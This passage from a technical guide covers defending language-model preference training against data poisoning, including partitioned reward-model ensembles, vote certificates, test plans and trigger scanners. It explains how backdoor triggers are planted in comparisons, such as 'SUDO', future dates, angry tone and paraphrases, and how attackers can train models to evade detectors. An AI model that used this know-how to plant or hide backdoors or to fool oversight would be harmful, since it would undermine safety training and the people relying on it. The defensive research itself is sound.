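Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea to prove guarantees for image classifiers. For reward models, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a number of shares, k, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each comparison into a number. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines the comparison's share.
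2. Train one reward model on each share.
3. To judge two answers, let each model vote for the one it scores higher, and take the majority's choice.

A comparison's share must depend only on that comparison, or adding one item could move others to different shares. The hash that assigns the shares should also ignore the label. Levine and Feizi count a changed item as one removal and one addition, which can affect two shares. If the hash uses only the prompt and the two answers, sorted alphabetically, a comparison with a flipped label stays in the same share, so the flip affects only that share.

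The certificate follows from counting votes. Let the winning answer have a votes and the other answer b. If p shares contain poison, at most p votes are wrong, and the worst case moves all of them from the winner to the loser. The winner stays ahead as long as

a − p > b + p, which means p < (a − b)/2.

If 50 reward models vote 38 to 12, poisoning up to 12 shares of the data cannot change the winner. Poisoning 13 could tie the vote at 25 each. The team can also apply this reasoning to data that already contains poison. If no more than 12 shares are affected, clean data would have produced the same winner. This holds whatever the attacker wrote, including a trigger in the prompt.

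The proof requires an untouched share to produce exactly the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sorted the data and fixed the random seeds. They also corrected the code they built on, which had calculated normalization constants from the whole training set and so let data in one share slightly affect models trained on the others. This problem could be much larger for reward models. Rando and Tramèr's main pipeline used all the preferred answers for supervised fine-tuning. If 50 reward models started from a language model trained that way, one poisoned comparison could affect all 50.

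### How many poisoned comparisons it covers

Splitting harmless-base into 50 shares gives each reward model about 851 comparisons. If an attacker scatters 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5% of the data) at random, each share receives about four, and on average only one share receives none. The certificate holds for at most 12 poisoned shares, so it guarantees nothing at this poisoning rate.

To withstand 212 poisoned shares, the winner needs a lead of at least 425 votes. Even a unanimous vote would require 425 shares of about 100 comparisons each. If the winner gets 76% of the votes, as in the example, the team needs 818 shares of 52 comparisons.

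Models trained on so little data make more errors and agree less, which shrinks the lead. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small images in ten classes. In the table, the median certificate is the number of changes that at least half of the test images can withstand.

| What the method splits | Shares | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
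|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 images added or removed |
| Images and labels | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Images and labels | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 labels flipped |
| Labels only | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

In the last three rows, all the models shared features learned from the unlabelled images, and each model saw only its own share of the labels. Fifty labels per model were enough for good accuracy. A team could imitate this by freezing a language model that has never seen the comparisons and training only a final scoring layer on each share. But preference labels are much noisier than image labels, so 50 per model would probably give lower accuracy.

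*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that cleverer voting cannot help much. If its conjecture is true, partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn from as little data as possible. Refinements such as the overlapping shares in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) can improve the certificate, but the main limit is how many comparisons a reward model needs. If each model needs 5,000, harmless-base can be split into eight shares, and even a unanimous vote withstands only three poisoned comparisons.

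### Protection beyond the certificate

The certificate assumes that one poisoned item is enough to control a model, which is rarely true. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) planted backdoors in 1.28 million ImageNet images and compared a single model with a vote among 16 models.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 shares |
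|---|---|---|---|
| Large black patch | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| Large black patch | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| Large black patch | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| One black pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One black pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Splitting the data into 16 shares leaves the poisoning rate in each share roughly the same but divides the number of poisoned items by 16. It therefore helps if a model needs a certain number of poisoned examples to learn the trigger, but not if only the rate matters. Nobody knows which is true for preference comparisons. The cautious assumption here is that the rate matters, in which case splitting would give no protection beyond the certificate. This differs from the estimate of an attacker's poison budget, where the cautious assumption was that the number matters.

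Splitting the data can greatly reduce accuracy. With 16 shares, accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell from 52.5% to 18.3%. On the easier task of including the right class among 100 guesses, it fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%. Choosing between two answers is closer to the easier task, but noisy labels make it harder. Wang and Feizi recommend training one model on a small sample first. If a reward model trained on 851 comparisons is much worse than one trained on all of them, 50 shares are too many.

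Training takes little extra computation, since each model is trained only on its own share of the data. Wang and Feizi also used narrower networks, which cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but predictions took six to eight times as long. A team using PPO would have to run every reward model on every new answer.

### Counting annotators instead of comparisons

The certificate becomes more useful if the team puts all of an annotator's labels in the same share. A dishonest annotator then controls at most one vote, whether they poison ten comparisons or 1,700, so a 38 to 12 vote withstands 12 dishonest annotators.

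Harmless-base couldn't support 50 equal shares split by annotator, because about 20 workers supplied most of Anthropic's data. With 20 shares, each built around one busy worker, nine dishonest annotators couldn't overturn a unanimous vote, and four couldn't overturn a 15 to 5 vote. Splitting the data by comparison instead would let one busy worker poison every share. The drawback of splitting by annotator is that each reward model learns the preferences of only a few people, so the models may disagree more often.

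Grouping the data by annotator doesn't work well when one person writes a prompt and others rank its answers, because each comparison depends on several people and a dishonest writer's prompts could end up in many shares. The team could avoid this by dividing the annotators into fixed groups who write and rank only for one another, and making one share from each group's data.

Fake accounts weaken the guarantee, because the certificate is based on the number of accounts and one person can open many. To overturn a 38 to 12 vote, an attacker needs accounts in 13 shares, or about 15 accounts if the team assigns them at random. Identity checks make each account harder to get, but the team can also group the data by something harder to create in large numbers, such as the vendor. Wang and Feizi mention a method that groups data by when it arrived. If each share covers a different week, an attack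 that lasts three weeks reaches three shares, however many accounts take part.

### Rules for combining scores

A majority vote among the reward models picks the better of two answers, but PPO needs a score for each answer. Before combining the models' scores, the team must put them on a common scale, for example by subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer from its other scores.

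The team can then take the mean, minimum or median of the scores, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Suppose five reward models, each trained on a separate share of the data, score a harmful answer and a refusal to a triggered prompt. Four give the harmful answer −2 and the refusal 0. The fifth contains the backdoor and gives one answer an extreme score. Each cell shows the combined score of the harmful answer, followed by that of the refusal.

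| Rule | Fifth model gives the harmful answer +20 | Fifth model gives the refusal −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4 / 0 | −2 / −4 |
| Minimum | −2 / 0 | −2 / −20 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | −5.3 / 0 | −2 / −10.4 |
| Median | −2 / 0 | −2 / 0 |

Only the median ranks the refusal first in both cases. The minimum and the disagreement penalty prevent a single model from promoting a bad answer, but they let a single model keep a good one from ranking first. Limiting every score to the range from −5 to 5 would make the mean rank the refusal first in both cases, but it would not fix the minimum.

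The median also has its own certificate. With 50 models, an attacker who poisons 12 shares can't push the median below the 13th lowest or above the 38th lowest of the scores that the models would have given without poison, though that range may be wide.

If all five models learned the backdoor from the same data, every rule for combining their scores would rank the harmful answer higher. The disagreement penalty would be small because the models would give similar scores.

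### What ensembles are known to prevent

Researchers developed reward-model ensembles to prevent *overoptimization*, in which a language model exploits errors in the reward model, so that its answers score higher but get worse. Experiments on these ensembles use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of many answers, taking the lowest score in the ensemble and penalizing disagreement between the models each prevented overoptimization completely. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small penalty for moving away from the reference model to eliminate it.

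*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation an ensemble needs by giving one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three scoring layers. When scored by the gold model, this worked about as well as three separate reward models. But a shared network would remove the protection of partitioned training, because a poisoned comparison could change the features that all three layers use.

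No published experiment appears to have tested whether an ensemble of reward models trained on the same data resists a planted trigger. The results on random label noise don't show whether it would, because random errors, unlike a trigger, give the models no common rule to learn.

### Why the guarantee stops at the comparison

A certificate for one comparison does not extend to the language model that PPO trains. The reward models will split almost evenly on many pairs of answers, and a single poisoned share can reverse those results. Each reversal changes the language model slightly, so it generates different answers in the next step and the reward models compare different pairs. Ignoring close votes doesn't solve this, because one poisoned share can also push a vote across the cut-off.

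In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) face the same problem within a single answer. They train a separate language model on each share of the data, and the models vote on every token. A certificate for the tenth token is useless if the attacker can change the second, because the models then continue from different text.

They also distinguish between proving that an answer can't change at all and proving that it can't become a particular harmful one. Suppose 50 models vote on the first token, with 21 votes for "You", 20 for "To", 7 for "First" and 2 for the token the attacker wants. Poisoning one share is enough to replace "You" with "To", which may be harmless. The attacker must poison 13 shares to make the harmful token win, because it needs votes from both leading tokens.

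With preference training, Ghitu and Wicker could certify that the first eight tokens would not change, which is far short of a full answer. In one setting, they ruled out a chosen harmful output over 20 or more tokens in over 90% of cases, with up to nine changes to the training data. Voting also gave protection beyond what was certified, reducing the success of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. This is the closest available test of partitioning against planted triggers in language models, but it doesn't involve reward models. The main drawback of voting is that it is slow, because every model has to process every token. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantees.

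Their certificates were stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO, although *PoisonBench* found supervised fine-tuning far easier to poison. The two results are compatible because a certificate measures how closely models trained on separate shares of the data agree. Models that imitate similar answers may agree closely even if a few poisoned examples could corrupt any one of them.

### Separate data for the two stages

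A much easier way to separate the data is to use different suppliers for the supervised fine-tuning data and the reward model's training data. The Best-of-Venom attack relied on poisoning both stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the language model to mention the named target, and the poisoned reward model then selected those answers.

To test what happens when only the first stage is poisoned, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers. After supervised fine-tuning and after the first round of reinforcement learning, the clean model picked few answers with the planted mention, even when the poisoned reward model preferred them. It picked them often only once most of the available answers contained the mention. The researchers didn't train the language model on the clean model's choices, so the experiment shows only the first effect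 of splitting the data, not the final result.

Their other measurements help explain why separation works. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model scored the planted answer above the original preferred one in at least 82.8% of pairs. Clean reward models did so on average in 22% of pairs on Anthropic's data and 65% on the Reddit data, so separation would leave a smaller margin of safety on the Reddit data. If only the reward model is poisoned, Baumgärtner and colleagues expect the attack to work mainly when the language model already mentions the target in more than 5.3% of its answers.

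Splitting one supplier's data at random between the stages would not have the same effect, because both halves would contain poison. With half as many planted comparisons in Anthropic's data, the reward model still scored the planted answer higher in 86% of pairs, above the 82.8% threshold.

An attacker planting a jailbreak backdoor gains from poisoning both stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* compared two attacks on DPO with the smallest Qwen3 model. One poisoned 1.5% of the comparisons, while the other poisoned 1% of the comparisons and 0.5% of the refusal examples. The second attack reached a high success rate faster, so about 22 poisoned refusal examples helped the attacker more than about 213 extra poisoned comparisons. With PPO, the backdoor worked only when the attacker poisoned both stages.

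Splitting the data protects less when the model already shows the unwanted behaviour. In Duan and colleagues' experiments with image generators, the attacker poisoned 2% of the reward model's data and nothing else. Before the attack, Stable Diffusion 3.5 put blood in 4.7% of its pictures of traffic accidents. Reinforcement learning with the poisoned reward model raised this to 92.6%. The same method failed to make the model draw cats in an anime style, which it had not done in any of 256 pictures before the attack. A team worried about a bias that its model already shows occasionally should therefore reserve its most trusted data for the reward model.

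## Testing the trained model for planted behaviour

A team that has screened its data, changed its loss or split its reward models still has to check whether these defences worked. It can test them by attacking a copy of its own pipeline, where it knows what it planted. It can also search the finished model for triggers that someone else planted, but this is much less reliable.

### What to measure

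*PoisonBench* compares each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same training on unpoisoned data. If f is the share of answers that show the planted behaviour,

attack success = f(poisoned, with trigger) − f(clean)

stealth = 1 − | f(poisoned, without trigger) − f(clean) |.

A stealth score of 100% means the poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also measures the attack's success on triggers that resemble the planted ones but never appeared in training. This measure matters when the trigger is a style or topic instead of a fixed phrase.

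The team also has to measure general ability, since a defence can reduce attack success to zero by making the model useless. Poison can also damage ability, sometimes only on prompts that contain the trigger, which an ordinary test wouldn't include. A clean Qwen1.5-14B beat the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time. After *PoisonBench* planted mentions of Trump, the win rate on triggered prompts was 26%.

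Good scores on clean prompts don't show whether a model has a backdoor, because poisoned models get them too. In *PoisonBench*, the attack that inserts names usually worked on Qwen2.5-14B and almost never on Yi-1.5-9B. Qwen's average stealth score was 99.9% and Yi's was 99.4%, so the badly compromised model looked slightly cleaner. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and backdoored models pass a safety test as often as clean ones, a model that passes still has a one-in-a-hundred chance of having a backdoor.

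Testing a model on clean prompts can expose a clumsy attack. In the Starbucks attack, Llama 2 13B had a stealth score of only 84%, so its behaviour on ordinary prompts had shifted by 16 points. However, a good score on clean prompts doesn't show that a model is free of planted behaviour.

### How to test a defence

A sound test goes as follows:

1. Plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data, before the first stage of the defence, so that the poison has to get past the votes, the filters and the loss.
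2. Run the whole pipeline on this data, once with the defence and once without.
3. Run it on unpoisoned data, again with and without the defence.
4. Repeat with other triggers and other poisoning rates.
5. Let the person who designs the attack know how the defence works.

The undefended run shows whether the attack works without a defence. A defence tested only on Yi-1.5-9B would look perfect, because the attack fails on that model even when it is undefended. The clean runs show how much the defence reduces the model's ability and how often an unpoisoned model misbehaves.

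Reporting only the reduction in attack success can make a defence look more effective than it is. Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences on a Llama 3.2 1B model with 10% poisoned data. The strongest, which averages the model's weights with those of other models, made a large reduction in attack success on unseen triggers, from 76% to 53%, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time.

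The last step is easy to skip, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows why it matters. Khilar's method looks for a trigger in a model's weights without running the model. It identified part of the true trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models. Khilar then trained eight models as an attacker might, adding the method's detection score to the training loss as a penalty. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time.

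That attacker controlled the training, unlike someone who only supplies comparisons. For a team that trains its own model, a fair test uses an attacker who knows the filter's rules and thresholds and has a realistic number of accounts, but can change only the comparisons.

### A test plan for harmless-base

A team training with DPO on harmless-base could plant four triggers: an odd word, an everyday phrase, a future date and an angry tone. It would plant each one at two rates, 0.5% (212 comparisons, selected by margin) and 5% (2,127). Training with and without the defence gives 16 poisoned runs and two clean ones. The team should test the date and tone triggers on years and phrasings it left out of the poisoned data.

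Each model then answers 500 harmful prompts three times: as written, with the trigger, and with an unrelated odd phrase. The unrelated phrase shows whether any strange text would have the same effect. The prompts must be new to the model and to whoever tuned the defence. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, divided the same data into 42,000 comparisons for training, 500 for developing methods and 2,300 kept private for final scoring, which is a sensible split to copy.

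A measured rate is only an estimate. If k of n answers are harmful, p = k/n, and the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

Unlike the simpler textbook formula, it gives sensible answers when p is near zero.

| Measured rate | 100 prompts | 500 prompts | 2,300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–3.7% | 0–0.8% | 0–0.2% |
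| 2% | 0.6–7.0% | 1.1–3.6% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 10% | 5.5–17.4% | 7.7–12.9% | 8.8–11.3% |
| 50% | 40–60% | 46–54% | 48–52% |

Zero harmful answers to 500 prompts rule out a true rate above about 0.8%. If the clean model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the difference between the two models is uncertain by about 1.7 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a surviving backdoor, but a slight general decline in safety is harder to detect, so the release candidate should answer all 2,300 prompts without the trigger.

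The judge's errors add to this. When Dutta and colleagues checked 200 answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with people about what was harmful 98.5% of the time. An error rate of 1.5% could produce seven or eight false successes in 500 answers, so a person should read every answer that the judge marks as harmful.

The interval also accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. A second training run on the same data may produce a quite different model. If a defence fails in a third of training runs, there is a 30% chance that the failure appears in none of three runs, and a 4% chance that it appears in none of eight. The team could do each of the 18 runs once, then repeat the defended run with the worst result seven more times, using new random seeds.

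Evaluators should set the pass mark before testing. One reasonable rule requires the attack to succeed against the undefended model on at least half of the triggered prompts, and the defended model to stay within two points of the clean model in every repeat.

### Triggers that reach beyond the training data

These tests cover only triggers that the team thought of. An attacker may choose a trigger that nobody would guess, and the model may also respond to triggers that the attacker didn't plant.

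*PoisonBench* poisoned 3% of a dataset, adding "Current year: 2024" to half of those prompts and "Current year: 2025" to the other half. The clean prompts used 2022 or 2023. The table shows the trained models' helpfulness scores, including scores for years that never appeared in training.

| Year in the prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (unseen) | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2023 (clean) | 63.2 | 63.1 |
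| 2024 (poisoned) | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 (poisoned) | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 (unseen) | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 (unseen) | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models had learned something like "from 2024 onwards". Version numbers worked similarly, though less strongly in Llama-3-8B. A model with this backdoor could pass every test before its release and become unhelpful on a later date, so a tester should try future dates and version numbers. The boundary was easy to learn because every prompt in this experiment included a year. Models would learn it less clearly from real preference data.

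Dutta and colleagues used an emotion as the trigger. Their backdoor was meant to make a model comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry. They had GPT-4.1 write over 5,000 angry remarks, chose a varied and representative set, and added these to violent prompts with flipped labels. The comparison attack used the single word "SUDO" as its trigger. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after DPO.

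| Attack | Poisoning rate | Harmful answers, trained triggers | Harmful answers, unseen angry remarks | Harmful answers, normal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 1% | 71% | 48% | 24% |
| 100 angry remarks | 1% | 69% | 72% | 24% |
| "SUDO" | 10% | 87% | 51% | 28% |
| 2,000 angry remarks | 10% | 86% | 86% | 28% |

The backdoor worked as well on new remarks as on the ones in the training data, and about as well when the remarks covered new topics. In 75% of conversations where the model first refused and the user then grew angry, the model complied within three attempts.

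However, the 86% overstates the effect of the angry remarks. A model poisoned with only "SUDO" gave harmful answers to 51% of the same angry prompts, and both models gave harmful answers to 28% of normal prompts. The assistants were weakly trained, which probably also explains why the attack worked with PPO at a 1% poisoning rate, far below Rando and Tramèr's 5%, since PPO had plenty of harmful answers to reinforce.

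The trigger can also differ from prompt to prompt. In *AdvBDGen* (AAAI 2026), Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues trained a language model to reword each prompt so that its meaning stays the same but another model can learn to recognize the rewording. With 3% of the data poisoned, these rewordings worked about as well as a fixed trigger phrase. The attacker can produce many more rewordings, 40–60% of which also set off the backdoor.

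This makes removal difficult. The researchers assumed a defender who had already found 1,000 of the triggers, attached them to prompts with correct labels and trained the model again. This retraining removed a backdoor that used a fixed phrase far more thoroughly than one that used rewordings. A team that tests a removal method on only one fixed phrase would miss this difference. Latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well despite disturbances to its internal activity, greatly weakened both kinds of backdoor, though it can make the model somewhat less capable.

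*You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to fragments scattered across a conversation, and others that activate when someone fine-tunes the model. Single-turn tests of the finished model can't detect either kind.

### The competition to find hidden triggers

In 2024, Rando, Croce and colleagues invited teams to find the triggers in five Llama 2 7B models they had poisoned using Rando and Tramèr's method. For each model, a team had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers to a private set of prompts as harmful as possible. Teams received the models, the training and development data, a clean reward model to score harmfulness, and starter code. A month before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

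The score was the sum of the five models' average safety rewards, so lower was better for the entrants. It was 12.0 with no string added and −37.7 with the true triggers.

| Entry | Score | Share of the true triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| First | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third | −20.4 | 65% |

The runner-up found one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. For the model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger, the winner found a string that worked better than the real trigger and shared no token with it. No entry came close to matching the effect of the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", which had an average reward of −12.0, compared with −7.0 for the best string submitted. Five of the 12 entries achieved little or nothing.

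Random strings also had some effect, lowering one model's average reward from 2.8 to −0.5. A test plan therefore needs an unrelated phrase as a control.

The two best teams used the same shortcut to find the triggers. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and training changes these numbers for tokens that appear unusually often. The five models started from the same point but had different triggers, so the teams looked for tokens whose numbers differed most between one model and the others. For four of the models, this reduced the candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62.

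Rando and colleagues warn that a defender will rarely have such a set of related models. A team that trains its own models could create one by training a separate copy on each supplier's comparisons. Rando and colleagues also poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, and a trigger planted in 0.5% of the data may be much harder to detect.

### What newer searches achieve

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner with the strongest results, which was built at Microsoft. It relies on poisoned models memorizing their poisoned training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways, which often makes the model reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments that recur, then looks for ones that draw the model's attention away from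 the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because the samples are small, the Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 74% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 23%. When the scanner missed a model, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code.

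A scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger phrase, because other text can also set off a backdoor. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could set off a backdoor, almost regardless of their position. An attacker could, however, train the model to ignore near misses.

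Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, whereas a jailbreak backdoor produces a different answer to every request. It recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several. All the tested models learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, so the scanner's performance on models trained on poisoned comparisons is unknown.

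Leaked text is less useful against a trigger with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 free outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the poisoned model to output its own trigger. The model proposes candidate triggers and is rewarded for short ones that make it misbehave on a batch of prompts. The searcher must know what the backdoor does, but a team worried about jailbreaks can assume that the backdoor enables them. Across five kinds of backdoor, training the model to behave safely on the recovered triggers reduced attack success by 73% on average. These backdoors also came from supervised fine-tuning.

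A team that holds the training data has a simpler option for fixed phrases, because the trigger must be somewhere in the prompts. It can list the 10,000 most suspicious phrases and add each one to ten harmful requests. If the model normally complies with 2% of such requests, about nine phrases that aren't triggers will produce three or more harmful answers by chance. A trigger that works half the time has a 95% chance of doing so. Retesting the phrases that reach this threshold on 100 prompts each would separate the real triggers from the false positives.

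*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple classifiers that detect when a backdoor is active from a model's internal activity, although their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They can detect a backdoor only once somebody uses the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a released model than to searching for backdoors before release.

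### When a test finds something

The team should first confirm the finding on new prompts, with unrelated phrases as a control, and then trace it to the preference data. If the trigger is a phrase, a text search will show which comparisons contain it and who supplied them. If it is a style or a topic, influence scores can point to the comparisons that produced the behaviour.

Running the trigger on saved checkpoints helps to show which stage introduced the backdoor. If the model responded to the trigger before preference training, the comparisons are not the only source, and the team has to examine the fine-tuning examples or the starting model. If an early checkpoint doesn't respond, the stage that produced it could still be a source, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor.

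The team should then remove all data from the responsible supplier or account, including comparisons that look harmless, because the attacker may have planted a second trigger. It should retrain from a checkpoint that predates the poison. Further safety training on the poisoned model is a poor substitute for retraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such training failed to remove backdoors and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. If the model is already in use, unlearning a recovered trigger may work as a temporary measure while the team blocks prompts that contain it.

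The team has to repeat all the tests on the retrained model, using the recovered trigger and variants of it, and search again for other triggers. It should also run the same tests on the old poisoned model. If the old model passes too, the tests are too weak to show that the backdoor is gone.
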